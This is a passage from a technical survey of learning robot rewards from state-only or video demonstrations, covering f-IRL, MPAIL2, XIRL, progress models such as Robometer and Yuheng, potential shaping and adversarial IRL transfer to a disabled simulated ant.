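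where the covariance is over the learner's runs $\tau$ and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature from before. The function $h$ depends on the chosen divergence. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence from expert to learner it is simply $h(u)=-u$.

Suppose one parameter sets the reward for keeping a pole upright. If runs with more upright states also contain more of the states that the expert visits more often than the learner does, the covariance is negative, and a gradient descent step raises that parameter. Once learner and expert match, the ratio is 1 in every state. The first sum is then the same for every run, so the covariance is zero and the reward stops changing. A classifier that gives the same output in every state therefore leaves the reward unchanged, whereas in GAIfO it would erase the reward.

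In the two-state example, with $\beta = 1$ and a step size of 1, the first update raises the reward of G by 0.21 and lowers that of L by the same amount. After further updates, the difference between the two rewards settles at 0.9, which makes a learner move to G 71% of the time. f-IRL's estimate is slightly below the true difference of 1 because it counts all steps equally, while the demonstrator discounts later rewards.

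Ni and colleagues tested whether the learned rewards could be reused. They gave each method one expert trajectory on simulated robots, kept only the reward it learned, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The table gives the new policy's true score as a share of the expert's.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Half Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| f-IRL | 93% | 88% | 102% | 82% |
| Maximum entropy IRL with a neural network | 93% | 92% | 96% | 79% |

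The older method did about as well, so the choice of divergence seems to matter less than having a separate reward that forward learning has to satisfy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also separate out a reward, aiming for one that still works when the dynamics change.

f-IRL compares single states, not transitions. Torabi and colleagues warn that matching states alone can fail on cyclic tasks. An arm that circles clockwise passes through the same positions as one that circles anticlockwise, for example. Including velocities in the state removes this particular ambiguity.

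### Two ways to do without a classifier

Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*, directly measure the distance between the learner's transitions and those of a demonstration. After each attempt, a program matches the two sets so that the total distance between matched transitions is as small as possible. It may split one transition across several matches. Each learner transition's reward is the negative of its share of the total distance. With one demonstration, the learner reached at least 95% of the expert's score on the four robots in the table above and 74% on a simulated humanoid. When Chang and colleagues ran f-IRL themselves, its policies reached 42% on Walker2d and 47% on Ant, compared with the 90% and 82% that Ni and colleagues had reported. The experts were different, but a gap this large suggests that f-IRL is sensitive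 to its settings.

The pairing depends on the whole attempt, so the same transition can receive different rewards in different attempts, and there is no fixed reward function to transfer to a second robot. That robot would need the recordings and would have to compute distances in the same state variables. Someone also has to decide how many degrees of tilt count as much as a centimetre of displacement.

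*IL-flOw* (Chang, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues) fits a density model to the demonstrated transitions and uses the logarithm of the estimated density as the reward. This reward is fixed before the learner starts, which avoids the instability of training two networks against each other. But without a baseline, a transition that is common because of gravity gets the same reward as an equally common one that the demonstrator worked to achieve.

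### A person's motion on a four-legged robot

A reward that goes flat may not matter if the second robot does the practising, because the policy is what counts. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, tried this with a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot carrying a gripper. People recorded 30 state-only demonstrations of approaching and picking up an object, without using a robot. Some of the motions were deliberately too fast or too steeply tilted for the Go2.

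Plain GAIfO also rewards the robot for imitating motions it can't perform. Takebayashi and colleagues therefore train another network to reconstruct transitions the robot has already produced. If this network reconstructs a demonstrated transition badly, the robot has probably never done anything like it, and that transition gets less weight in the classifier's training. The weights rise as the robot gains experience. In a simple test with a moving point, the average weight rose during training from 0.14 to 0.92 for feasible demonstrations and from 0.02 to 0.14 for infeasible ones.

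The policies were trained in a simulator, on top of an existing walking controller. On the real Go2, the weighted method succeeded in 30 of 40 trials and plain GAIfO in 6. This is good evidence that a person's recorded states can be used to train a robot with a different body, but not that the learned reward is transferable, since a third robot would have to repeat the whole procedure with the recordings. The weights also can't be used to tell whether a motion is impossible for the robot or one it hasn't discovered yet.

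### MPAIL2 on two robot arms

Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) moved training from simulation to real robots in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*. Their method, MPAIL2, learns from camera images without using a simulator, pre-trained networks, human-provided rewards or the demonstrator's actions. Its predecessor, MPAIL, relied on large amounts of simulated practice.

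An encoder network compresses each observation, normally two small camera images and the arm's own readings, into a latent state $z$ of 512 numbers. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the present one and the action. Both networks train only on predicting what the robot will observe, so they don't depend on the task. A reward network scores pairs of successive latent states, and training maximises

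$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[r(z,z')] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}[r(z,z')] - \text{penalty},$$

where the penalty limits how steeply the reward can change. The robot's side of the comparison includes every attempt since the start of training. Even when the latest attempts look like the demonstrations, the early failures are still there as a contrast. Han and colleagues note that a reward trained only on recent attempts tends towards a constant.

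Value networks estimate the discounted reward that follows an action, and a policy network suggests sequences of seven actions. The planner makes the final choice. For each action, it generates 512 sequences, about 5% of them from the policy, predicts where they lead, and scores each by

$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\gamma^k r(z_k,z_{k+1}) + \gamma^7 Q(z_7,a_7),$$

where $a_7$ is the action that follows the seven planned steps. It keeps the best 64, generates new sequences around their weighted average, and repeats this five times before the arm moves. In the pushing task the arm took about ten actions a second, so the planner looked only 0.7 seconds ahead and the value networks had to account for everything later.

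Han and colleagues ran more than 96 training runs from scratch. A Franka arm pushed a block past a line and, in a separate task, put a mug on a plate. A Kinova Gen3 arm picked up a block and placed it beyond a line. The two block tasks had ten demonstrations each, and the mug task had 15. The figures below are success rates averaged over three training runs. "Best" is the most successful saved version of the networks, and "last" is the version at the end of training.

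| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, last | Best without planner | Best behaviour cloning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Push a block | 100% | 62% | 64% | 94% |
| Pick and place | 82% | 68% | 16% | 12% |
| Mug on plate | 55% | 35% | 4% | 34% |
| Push in new direction, networks transferred | 90% | 64% | 14% | 16% |
| Push in new direction, from scratch | 88% | 80% | 53% | 26% |
| Pick and place in new direction, networks transferred | 94% | 47% | 16% | 18% |
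| Pick and place in new direction, from scratch | 53% | 43% | 12% | 12% |
| Push a block, one external camera | 63% | 59% | 29% | 26% |

MPAIL2 reached 82% on pick-and-place in under 40 minutes, including resets and computation. Behaviour cloning reached 12%, although it had the demonstrator's actions. When the cloned policy missed the block, it often carried on with an empty gripper. After about ten minutes, MPAIL2 learned to go back and try again. On the first pushing task, however, behaviour cloning did better than the last version of MPAIL2.

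Reinforcement learning with prior data (RLPD), which received rewards as well as actions, scored 0% on all three initial tasks. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they gave RLPD little practice and no pre-trained image encoder, which earlier real-robot successes had nearly always used. The result shows that RLPD learns slowly from images under these conditions, but it is little evidence of how well RLPD would do with more practice.

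The gap between "best" and "last" is a serious practical problem because finding the best version requires robot time and a way to recognise success. Han and colleagues chose it afterwards by testing the saved versions. Picking the highest of several noisy test scores may also slightly inflate the result. They applied the same selection to the competing online methods, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

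This gap also changes the transfer result. At its best, pick-and-place in the new direction reached 94% with transferred networks and 53% from scratch, but by the end of training these had fallen to 47% and 43%. For pushing, the last version reached 64% with transferred networks and 80% from scratch. The gain in speed is clearer, as the best version for pushing arrived after 20 minutes with transferred networks and after 50 without them.

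The MPAIL2 experiments kept the same arm and provided new demonstrations for the new task, so they didn't test whether a reward transfers to another robot. When Han and colleagues transferred only the encoder and dynamics network and trained the reward, value and policy from scratch, the benefit was about the same. The benefit therefore came mainly from knowledge of how the arm and the objects move, which a different robot would have to relearn.

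The test with one external camera is more relevant to controlling a different robot, because a table camera can film a person or any robot, while a wrist camera moves with one particular arm. MPAIL2 reached 63% with demonstrations from the table camera alone. But the videos showed the same robot, steered by an operator, so the method didn't have to relate one body to another. People also put the objects back by hand between attempts, and workspace limits, rather than learned behavior, kept the arm safe.

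### What to watch during training

Classifier accuracy is easy to misread. An average loss near 0.69 means the classifier is doing no better than chance, either because the learner has matched the expert or because the classifier has learned very little. Near-perfect accuracy can mean it relies on an irrelevant difference, such as camera jitter or a different starting pose. Changing one state variable at a time, as Sohm and colleagues did, helps show which differences the classifier uses.

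When the reward is learned from images, the encoder should be monitored too. When Han and colleagues let the reward and value losses also train the encoder in a simulated pushing task, the latent states of all demonstrations collapsed to nearly a single point in four of five runs. The reward could no longer separate demonstrations from failures, and total successes fell from 244 to 100. Plotting the spread of the demonstrations' latent states reveals this collapse early.

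An engineer can check whether the reward has settled by scoring a fixed set of transitions with each saved version of it. In the same simulated task, the planner's success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than that of the policy alone early in training, while the reward was changing quickly. Late in training, the policy did better without the planner in four of five runs. By testing both during training, an engineer can tell when to switch to the policy alone.

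A correlation between the reward and task progress is weaker evidence than it looks. On the real pushing task, untrained reward networks correlated with the block's final position about as strongly as trained ones, though in random directions, so training mainly set the direction. Han and colleagues also compared a reward computed from observed transitions with one computed from states and actions. Both led to equal success, but late in training only the transition-based reward still ranked the robot's attempts better than chance. Leaving actions out of the recording therefore lost nothing, at least for this purpose, because once the robot acts like the demonstrator, only the outcomes still show which attempts went well.

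Anyone who wants to reuse the reward should first use it to train a new policy from scratch on the original robot or its simulator. If the new policy fails, there is no reason to expect the reward to work on a different robot.

### When to choose this family

Matching visited states makes sense when the robot can practise easily and safely and nobody has a trustworthy dynamics model or a suitable baseline. It needs few demonstrations and can teach recovery from mistakes that the demonstrator never made. If only one target robot matters and it shares state variables with the recording, running the loop directly on that robot removes the need for the reward to transfer.

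For several different robots, a separate reward like the one f-IRL learns is the better choice, provided it passes the retraining test. If the target robot isn't available until the reward is finished, the practice runs have to use the demonstrator's own body or a simulation of it. If that is also impossible, the original density-ratio method still works from two tables of transitions.

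## Learning a reward from video of another body

The methods so far mostly describe the demonstrator and the second robot in the same variables. A video of a person doesn't directly provide these, because it contains pixels instead of joint angles. The two bodies may also need to do the job differently. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, give the example of putting five pens in a cup. A person would probably scoop up all five at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one at a time. A reward for matching the person's states would penalise the gripper for this, even if it had no other way to do the task.

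One solution is to learn image features that ignore the body. Another is to reward only the object's movement. A third is to use a general model that estimates task progress from video.

### Features that ignore the body

XIRL stands for cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning. Zakka and colleagues train an encoder network $\phi$ that turns each camera image into 32 numbers, called its embedding. The training data are successful videos of several bodies doing the same task, and nobody has to label the bodies or mark which frames correspond. The training method, temporal cycle-consistency, finds the correspondence itself:

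1. Pick frame number $t$ from one video.
2. Compare its embedding with those of all frames in a second video, which may show a different body. Average the second video's embeddings, giving each a weight proportional to $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is its distance from the picked frame.
3. Compare this average with all frames of the first video in the same way. The weights now give the probability of returning to each frame, and therefore an expected frame number $\mu$.
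4. Adjust the encoder to reduce $(\mu - t)^2$, so that the trip ends where it began.

Suppose a video of a hand has three frames, which the encoder places at 0, 2 and 4 on a line. A slower video of a gripper has five, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A trip from the hand's middle frame goes to the gripper's frame at 2 and returns to the middle frame, so the penalty is zero. Suppose instead that the encoder mainly encodes which body is in the picture and places all the gripper's frames at 10. Every trip then goes to 10 and returns to the closest hand frame, which is the last one. A trip from the first frame ends two frames away from where it started, so the penalty is 4. The encoder can reduce this penalty by discarding the differences between the bodies and keeping whatever changes as the task advances.

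After training, Zakka and colleagues average the embeddings of the last frames of all the videos to get a goal $g$. The reward for an image $I$ is

$$r(I) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(I) - g \rVert^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the average distance between a video's first frame and the goal, which keeps the rewards in a convenient range. The second robot needs only the encoder and $g$, so it can learn without the original videos and at its own pace.

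The main test was a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent sweeps three pieces of debris into a marked zone. The agent's body was a long, medium or short stick, or a round gripper with two movable arms. The long stick can sweep up everything at once, and on average it finished more than twice as fast as the gripper. Zakka and colleagues collected 1,000 demonstrations from each of the four bodies, then trained the encoder on three and used its reward to train the fourth, holding out each body in turn. XIRL's reward worked better than three other learned rewards. In some cases, the held-out body learned faster from it than from the true reward, which arrives only at the end of an episode.

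They also trained an encoder on real videos of people pushing an object and used it to teach a simulated Sawyer robot arm. The arm needed less practice than with RLV, an earlier method that requires people to pair human and robot frames by hand. This comparison is only approximate because the RLV results came from its original paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm. Neither test used the reward to train a real robot. In the sweeping task, at least, the policy received the exact positions of the agent and the debris, so only the reward had to work from images.

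XIRL requires every video to show a success. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) studies learning without this requirement and uses human feedback to help. Even with perfect videos, an agent that has just started learning spends most of its time in failed states that the encoder never saw in training. The distance to an average last frame can also be misleading if the scene looks much the same at the start and the end, as when someone opens a box, takes something out and closes it again.

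### Rewarding the object's motion

If the task is to move an object, the reward can leave out the body entirely. Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*, need only one video of a person, from a camera that also measures depth. They first scan the object and its surroundings to build a simulated copy. A tracking program then estimates the object's pose in each frame of the video. In simulation, the robot earns a reward for keeping the object close to the recorded pose at each moment:

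$$r_t = e^{-\alpha d_t}, \qquad d_t = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \lVert T_t^{\text{video}} k_i - T_t^{\text{robot}} k_i \rVert.$$

Here $T_t^{\text{video}}$ and $T_t^{\text{robot}}$ are the recorded and simulated poses, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. The three anchor points $k_i$ are attached to the object, each at a distance $L$ from its centre along one of its axes. $L$ determines how much a rotation counts relative to a shift. If $L$ is 10 cm, a ten-degree turn about one axis moves two anchor points by 1.7 cm each, which lowers the reward as much as shifting the whole object by about 1.2 cm. For an object that looks the same from all sides, an engineer can move or remove anchor points so that turning it does not lower the reward.

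Lum and colleagues use the person's hand only to set the robot's starting position. They take the hand's pose just before the object starts to move and fit the robot's arm and fingers to it. The robot then learns its own movements through reinforcement learning in a simulator that varies properties such as mass and friction and pushes the object at random.

The trained policies then controlled a real Kuka arm with a four-fingered Allegro hand, without further training. The seven tasks used a snack box, a pitcher and a plate, and each policy attempted its task ten times. Success rates were 67% higher than for replaying the person's converted hand motion, 55% higher than for a replay that also adjusted to the object's starting position, and 68% higher than for behaviour cloning. The cloned policy's 30 training examples were all adjusted replays of the same imperfectly tracked hand, which put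 it at a disadvantage.

In the hardest task, the plate lies flat on the table and is too wide to grasp. The person tips it up against a wall, lifts it and puts it in a dish rack. When Lum and colleagues rewarded only closeness to the plate's final pose, or to a straight path towards it, the simulated robot tried to lift the plate directly and got stuck. When they rewarded following the full recorded path, it learned to use the wall. Also rewarding it for copying the person's fingertips slowed learning and didn't noticeably improve the final result. The person had raised the plate with the little and ring fingers, but the larger robot hand tipped it with its ring finger and clamped it between the other two.

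This is good evidence that a single video of a person can supply a usable reward for a very different hand. But the reward formula is fixed in advance, and the video provides only the path. Like the cost function for the aerobatic helicopter, the formula assumes that the demonstrator wanted exactly this path and speed.

The method also depends on a good tracker and simulator. Most failures occurred because the hand hid the object from the tracker or because the policy had learned to exploit errors in the simulated physics. Each task involved one moving rigid object, and Lum and colleagues tested only one robot. They expect it to work on other robots because nothing in the method is specific to the Allegro hand.

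### What a progress model learns to predict

A general progress model takes one or more images of an attempt, usually with a written instruction, and estimates how much of the task is done. One model is meant to work for many tasks and bodies, so a new task may need no new training. These models differ mainly in what they learn to predict.

The easiest target to obtain is elapsed time. In a successful video with $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the value $t/T$, which requires no labels. But if someone hesitates for four seconds of a ten-second video, the target rises by 0.4 without any progress on the task. The relation between elapsed time and progress also depends on the body. A third of the way through a video of the pen task, a person may not have put any pens in the cup, while a gripper may already have put in one or two.

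In a failed attempt, more elapsed time doesn't mean more progress, so *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a second target based on comparisons. The model is given two videos and an instruction, and predicts which video carries out the instruction better. A pair may show a success and a failure at the same task, two different tasks of which only one matches the instruction, or a normal video and a copy in which part of the action runs backwards. The way each pair is made determines the correct answer, so no person has to judge it.

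Robometer starts from an open vision-language model with four billion parameters, which takes images and text as input. Liang and colleagues trained it on 1,059,370 trajectories, mostly from 21 kinds of robot, with some videos of people. They also trained versions with fewer training targets to see what each target contributes. On new recordings of successful attempts, a version trained only on elapsed time gave scores that rose steadily, with a 0.93 correlation with time. But it was poor at ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, reaching 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding comparisons to the training raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The correlation with time barely changed, which isn't surprising, since a score that measured only elapsed time would correlate perfectly.

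The third kind of target describes what has physically happened. For the model *Yuheng*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) had large multimodal models write a scoring guide for each task and then score every frame by it. A pause leaves the score unchanged, and dropping the object lowers it. This produced 16,321 labelled trajectories, about one sixty-fifth as many as Robometer's.

When Yuheng scores a new image, it also receives several pictures from one demonstration, each with a progress value $p_i$. It outputs a probability $\pi_i$ for each picture, and the estimated progress is $\sum_i \pi_i p_i$. For example, if the pictures are at 0, 25, 70 and 100% progress, a training image labelled 56.5% has target probabilities of 0.3 for the second picture and 0.7 for the third.

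*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) needs no training target. It gives an existing video-language model the video of an attempt so far and a statement that the attempt completes the task. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model answers "True". This avoids asking the model for a percentage, which open models are bad at producing.

### Tests on new tasks and bodies

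Liang and colleagues collected their test recordings at three universities, with five robots and human hands. Three of these six bodies were absent from Robometer's training data. On this test set, Robometer's ranking score was 0.64, and the best rival, RoboReward, scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so part of its lead comes from its larger dataset. These scores combine familiar and unfamiliar bodies, so they don't show how much accuracy the model loses on a new one.

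TOPReward has no robot-specific training, although the underlying model may have seen robots in its original training data. Chen and colleagues tested it on successful attempts at 113 tasks with four types of robot. Its scores had a rank correlation with time of 0.94, compared with 0.86 for Robometer. A score based only on elapsed time would correlate better than either, so they also scored each of 20 final videos against 20 different instructions. After normalisation, 42% of TOPReward's total score went to the correct pairs, compared with 15% for Robometer and 5% for chance. So TOPReward responds to the task and not just to the length of the video.

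However, the method's results depend on the choice of model. On another robot dataset, the correlation was 0.87 with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B but only 0.43 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues suspect that Gemini's compulsory chat format partly explains the lower correlation, since adding such a format also worsened the open models' results.

Liu and colleagues built a harder test from 1,101 trajectories on 90 new tasks. About 60% of the trajectories did not succeed. In the table below, agreement combines how often a model orders pairs of frames correctly with how often it puts the end of an attempt in the right third of the scale. Error is the average difference between the model's progress estimate and the correct value, in percentage points.

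| Model | Agreement | Error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yuheng, 27 billion parameters | 75.7% | 9.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 75.5% | 12.0 |
| Yuheng, 4 billion parameters | 73.3% | 11.3 |
| Robometer, 4 billion parameters | 63.5% | 22.9 |
| Yuheng (4 billion), trained on elapsed time | 62.7% | 21.9 |
| Yuheng (27 billion), trained on elapsed time | 58.5% | 24.6 |

The elapsed-time versions in the last two rows also had the reference pictures, which suggests that Yuheng's advantage comes from its labels. But those versions couldn't learn from failed attempts or from comparisons between different videos, so the effect of the labels isn't completely isolated. Robometer had only the written instruction, while GPT-6 Astra received the same pictures as Yuheng. The test labels come from the same scoring procedure as Yuheng's training labels, which probably favours Yuheng somewhat, though people checked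 and corrected the test labels.

In the most relevant test of transfer between bodies, Liu and colleagues used four frames from a video of a human hand putting a cucumber in a crate to score two robots. The score reached 97.6% when a two-jawed gripper finished the task and 90.1% when a five-fingered robot hand did. It fell to nearly zero when the robot hand dropped the cucumber outside the crate. A cross-body reward should separate success from failure in this way, but the test covered only one task and three attempts.

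### Gains in robot learning

In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully, and that an accurate progress model may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot. Researchers can only tell whether a reward works by training a robot with it.

Robometer has the strongest results of this kind. Liang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a real Franka arm to improve $\pi_0$, an existing general-purpose robot policy. Robometer supplied the reward and detected when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. Within 45 minutes, success on one task rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when RoboReward supplied the reward. Each policy was tested 20 times, so the difference between the two, 17 successes against 11, could partly be luck. The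 difference was clearer on a two-stage task, where success was 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward, which was no improvement on the original policy. RoboReward often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object.

Robometer's training data included this type of arm, but two other experiments used robots absent from that data. On an SO-101 arm, Liang and colleagues trained policies from a fixed mixture of good and poor recordings. Policies trained with Robometer's reward succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. On a two-armed Trossen robot, they used Robometer to select useful parts of unlabelled recordings for further training. The resulting policies succeeded 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best alternative method's selection.

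Chen and colleagues used TOPReward to improve behaviour cloning. They collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks on a real SO-100 arm, and gave more weight to steps during which TOPReward's score rose. The weighted policies did better than ordinary cloning on all six tasks, earning 41 of 60 possible points to its 29, with partial successes counted. But this tests TOPReward only as a way of choosing what to copy. Maximising the score directly would give a robot more opportunity to exploit errors in it.

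*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a progress model to select data. It cuts recordings from a group of robots into segments and keeps the useful ones for the next round of training. With the same amount of human correction, this made the gains in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large.

In these experiments, the robots learned from recordings of robots or started with a policy trained on such recordings. None learned a task from a reward based on a video of a person doing that task. Yuheng can produce such a reward, but Liu and colleagues have not yet trained a robot with it.

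### Progress is not preference

Most progress models are not inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in the strict sense. IRL assumes that the demonstrator is choosing among alternatives and infers a reward that explains the choice. The model of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, for example, compared the chosen routes with the ones the drivers passed over, so it could estimate how many extra seconds a driver would spend to avoid a certain kind of turn. A progress model trained on videos of the same trips would learn that the car gets closer to its destination, but it would have no representation of the other routes and couldn't estimate what the driver was trying to avoid. Despite its name, XIRL doesn't model the demonstrator's choices either.

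This makes progress models simpler to use. They need no dynamics model or baseline transitions, and it doesn't matter whether gravity or the person filled the cup. But the reward may contain little about how the person wanted the task done. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer can't detect contact forces or grip stability until they have a visible effect.

With Yuheng, the engineer chooses part of the reward. In a drawer-closing task, Liu and colleagues raised the value of the middle reference picture from 20% to 60%, and the estimate for that moment rose from 20.3% to 59.9%. This makes the reward convenient to adjust, but it also means the estimate can't be a finding about what the demonstrator valued.

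A progress score $p$ also behaves more like a value function than a reward, since it describes how far there is still to go. Paying it out at every step can therefore cause trouble. If an attempt ends when the task is complete, a robot can earn more by hovering at 90% than by finishing. Liu and colleagues suggest paying for the change instead:

$$r_t = \gamma p_t - p_{t-1} + \text{a bonus for completing the task}.$$

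Without the bonus, this is the potential-shaping formula. Over an attempt, the intermediate scores cancel in the sum of discounted rewards, leaving only the first and the last. The robot therefore can't gain reward by hovering, and a wrong score in the middle may slow its learning but can't give a bad route a higher total than a good one. A wrong score at the end is more serious, because the model also determines when the robot gets the bonus.

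### Choosing by data, task and body

Rewarding the object's motion is the best-supported choice when the task involves a single rigid object that a camera can track and a simulator is available. It needs one video, and it is the only one of these approaches with results on transfer from a person's demonstration to a real robot of a different build. It also captures the object's path, which matters for tasks like tipping up the plate. However, the new body must be able to move the object along roughly the same path, which the gripper in the pen example couldn't do because it can't carry five pens at once.

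When the second robot has to do the steps in a different order, or the task involves cloth, liquid or many objects, a progress model is a better fit. If there is a video of one successful attempt, even by a human hand, Yuheng can use it as a reference. If there is only a written instruction, the options are Robometer and TOPReward, and Robometer has more evidence from actual reinforcement learning. It is sensible to check any of these scores on a few good and bad attempts by the new robot before training on them, since published averages are weak evidence of how well a score works for a particular body and camera.

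A feature space like XIRL's suits someone who has many videos of several different bodies succeeding at one task and wants a small, fast model. Liu and colleagues warn that distances in such spaces become less reliable when the viewpoint, lighting or body changes. If the videos show only one kind of body, nothing in the training pushes the features to ignore that body's peculiarities, and a new robot may get a low reward even when it does the task well.

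These rewards probably don't capture how gently the person sets down a glass, so a preference like that still requires force measurements or a hand-written reward term.

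## When the recovered reward holds on a robot with different dynamics

Rewards that fit the same recording may lead to the same behaviour on the first robot but different behaviour on a second one with different motors, weight or limbs. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lists the basic ambiguities: a constant reward makes all behaviour optimal, rescaling a reward does not change which behaviour is optimal, and two quite different rewards may both explain what the demonstrator did.

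If the demonstrator is entropy-regularised, its purposeful behaviour rules out a constant reward, under which it would act at random. A known inverse temperature also fixes the reward's scale. Potential shaping remains undetermined, and whether it does any harm on the second robot depends on how the program stores it.

### Shaping cancels along a trajectory

In symbols, potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(y)-\Phi(x)$ to the reward for moving from $x$ to $y$, with any function of the state as the potential $\Phi$. Along a trajectory $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$ the additions sum to

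$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(x_{t+1})-\Phi(x_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(x_T)-\Phi(x_0),$$

because each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If $\Phi$ is bounded, the first term on the right vanishes as $T$ grows. What remains is $-\Phi(x_0)$, which nothing the robot does can change. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

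This calculation doesn't depend on the dynamics, so it holds for any robot. If an attempt ends early, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(x_T)$ remains, so the engineer has to set the potential of all end states to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the result in 1999 and, as Fu and colleagues explain, also showed that no other kind of change to the reward is safe for someone who doesn't know the dynamics.

The density-ratio method's log ratio equals the state reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the demonstrator's value function. That value function belongs to the first robot, but shaping preserves the optimal policy for any potential function. A second robot could therefore use the log ratio of each transition directly as its reward, provided it keeps the same discount factor and time step. However, it would need a score for every transition it makes, including ones the first robot never made.

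### Two buttons that change places

Shaping becomes harmful when the program attaches it to actions. Suppose the robot in the two-state example, where G is worth 1 per step and L is worth 0, has two buttons. On the source robot, button A leads to G and button B leads to L, from either state. The density-ratio calculation gave a score of 0.352 for moving to G and −0.548 for moving to L. On this robot, the program can store those scores on either the transitions or the buttons with the same result, because each button always leads to the same state.

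On the target robot the wires are crossed, so A leads to L and B leads to G.

| Where the scores are stored | Button with the higher score | State the target stays in | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---:|
| On transitions | B | G | 1 |
| On buttons | A | L | 0 |

When the scores are assigned to the buttons, the target robot stays in L and earns nothing, although it could earn 1 per step. This happens because a button's score includes the value of the state that button used to lead to. The scores are the logarithms of the demonstrator's button probabilities plus a constant, so maximising them amounts to behaviour cloning. An entropy-regularised learner would press A 71% of the time, as the demonstrator did, and earn 0.29 per step instead of 0.71.

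Fu and colleagues found the same pattern in random environments with 16 states and four actions. Under new dynamics, a learned reward that depended on both state and action produced behavior only marginally better than acting at random, while one that depended only on state worked as well as the true reward.

Random transitions create another ambiguity, even when rewards are defined on transitions. If a button leads to L or G with equal probability, a reward of 1 for landing in G has the same average as a reward of 0.5 for either outcome. The demonstrator's choices can't distinguish the two rewards, but a robot able to choose between L and G would prefer G under the first and have no preference under the second. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites an earlier proof that knowing a transition reward only up to this kind of redistribution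 isn't enough for new environments.

### Adversarial IRL

*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced, was the first practical answer to the problem. It gives shaping a separate network, so that the reward network doesn't have to absorb it, and trains both inside a GAIL-style classifier with a fixed form:

$$D(x,u,y)=\frac{e^{f(x,u,y)}}{e^{f(x,u,y)}+\pi(u \mid x)}, \qquad f(x,u,y)=g(x)+\gamma h(y)-h(x).$$

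Here $\pi(u \mid x)$ is the probability that the learner's current policy assigns to action $u$ in state $x$, $g$ is the reward network, and $h$ is the shaping network. The learner trains on $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals $f-\log\pi(u \mid x)$, or $f$ plus a bonus for unlikely actions.

Once the learner matches the demonstrator, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. Here, though, this means that $e^f$ equals the demonstrator's action probability, so $f$ still contains information about the demonstrator's behavior. The engineer keeps $g$ for the second robot and discards $h$.

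The formula for $f$ has the same form as the one in Uchibe and Doya's classifier. The important difference is the term $\pi(u \mid x)$, which can't be computed for a demonstrated transition without the demonstrator's action, so this version of AIRL doesn't work on a state-only record.

Fu and colleagues make $g$ depend on the state alone because they prove that, when the true reward depends only on the state, no other kind of reward can give the right policy under all dynamics. They also prove that the recovered reward differs from the true one by a constant, and works under any dynamics, if both rewards depend only on the state, the recovered one reproduces the demonstrator's policy, and the source dynamics are *decomposable*.

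Decomposability requires all states to be linked, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The condition matters because a state-only reward can contain shaping only if every action from a given state leads to the same potential. In the button example, L can lead to L or to G, so the two must have equal potential, and the only shaping the reward can contain is a constant.

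### The ant with two disabled legs

To test whether a learned reward still works when the robot's dynamics change, Fu and colleagues recorded a simulated four-legged ant running forward and learned a reward from the recordings. They then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs and trained a new policy using only that reward. With AIRL's reward, the altered ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, although the intact ant had run sideways.

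Ni and colleagues later repeated the test with f-IRL and with a neural-network form of maximum entropy IRL, both of which learned from states alone. The scores below measure performance under the true reward.

| What the disabled ant used | Reported by | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| True reward | Fu and colleagues | 315.5 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, state-only reward | Ni and colleagues | 145.5 |
| f-IRL, state-only reward | Ni and colleagues | 141.1 |
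| AIRL, state-only reward | Fu and colleagues | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | Fu and colleagues | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | Fu and colleagues | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, copied from the intact ant | Fu and colleagues | −58.8 |

The ants with negative scores didn't move forward, and neither did one trained on a state-action version of AIRL's reward. GAN-GCL, an adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories, had trouble even with the original tasks, so its failure isn't evidence about transfer. GAIL is a more informative comparison because its policy had been nearly optimal on the intact ant.

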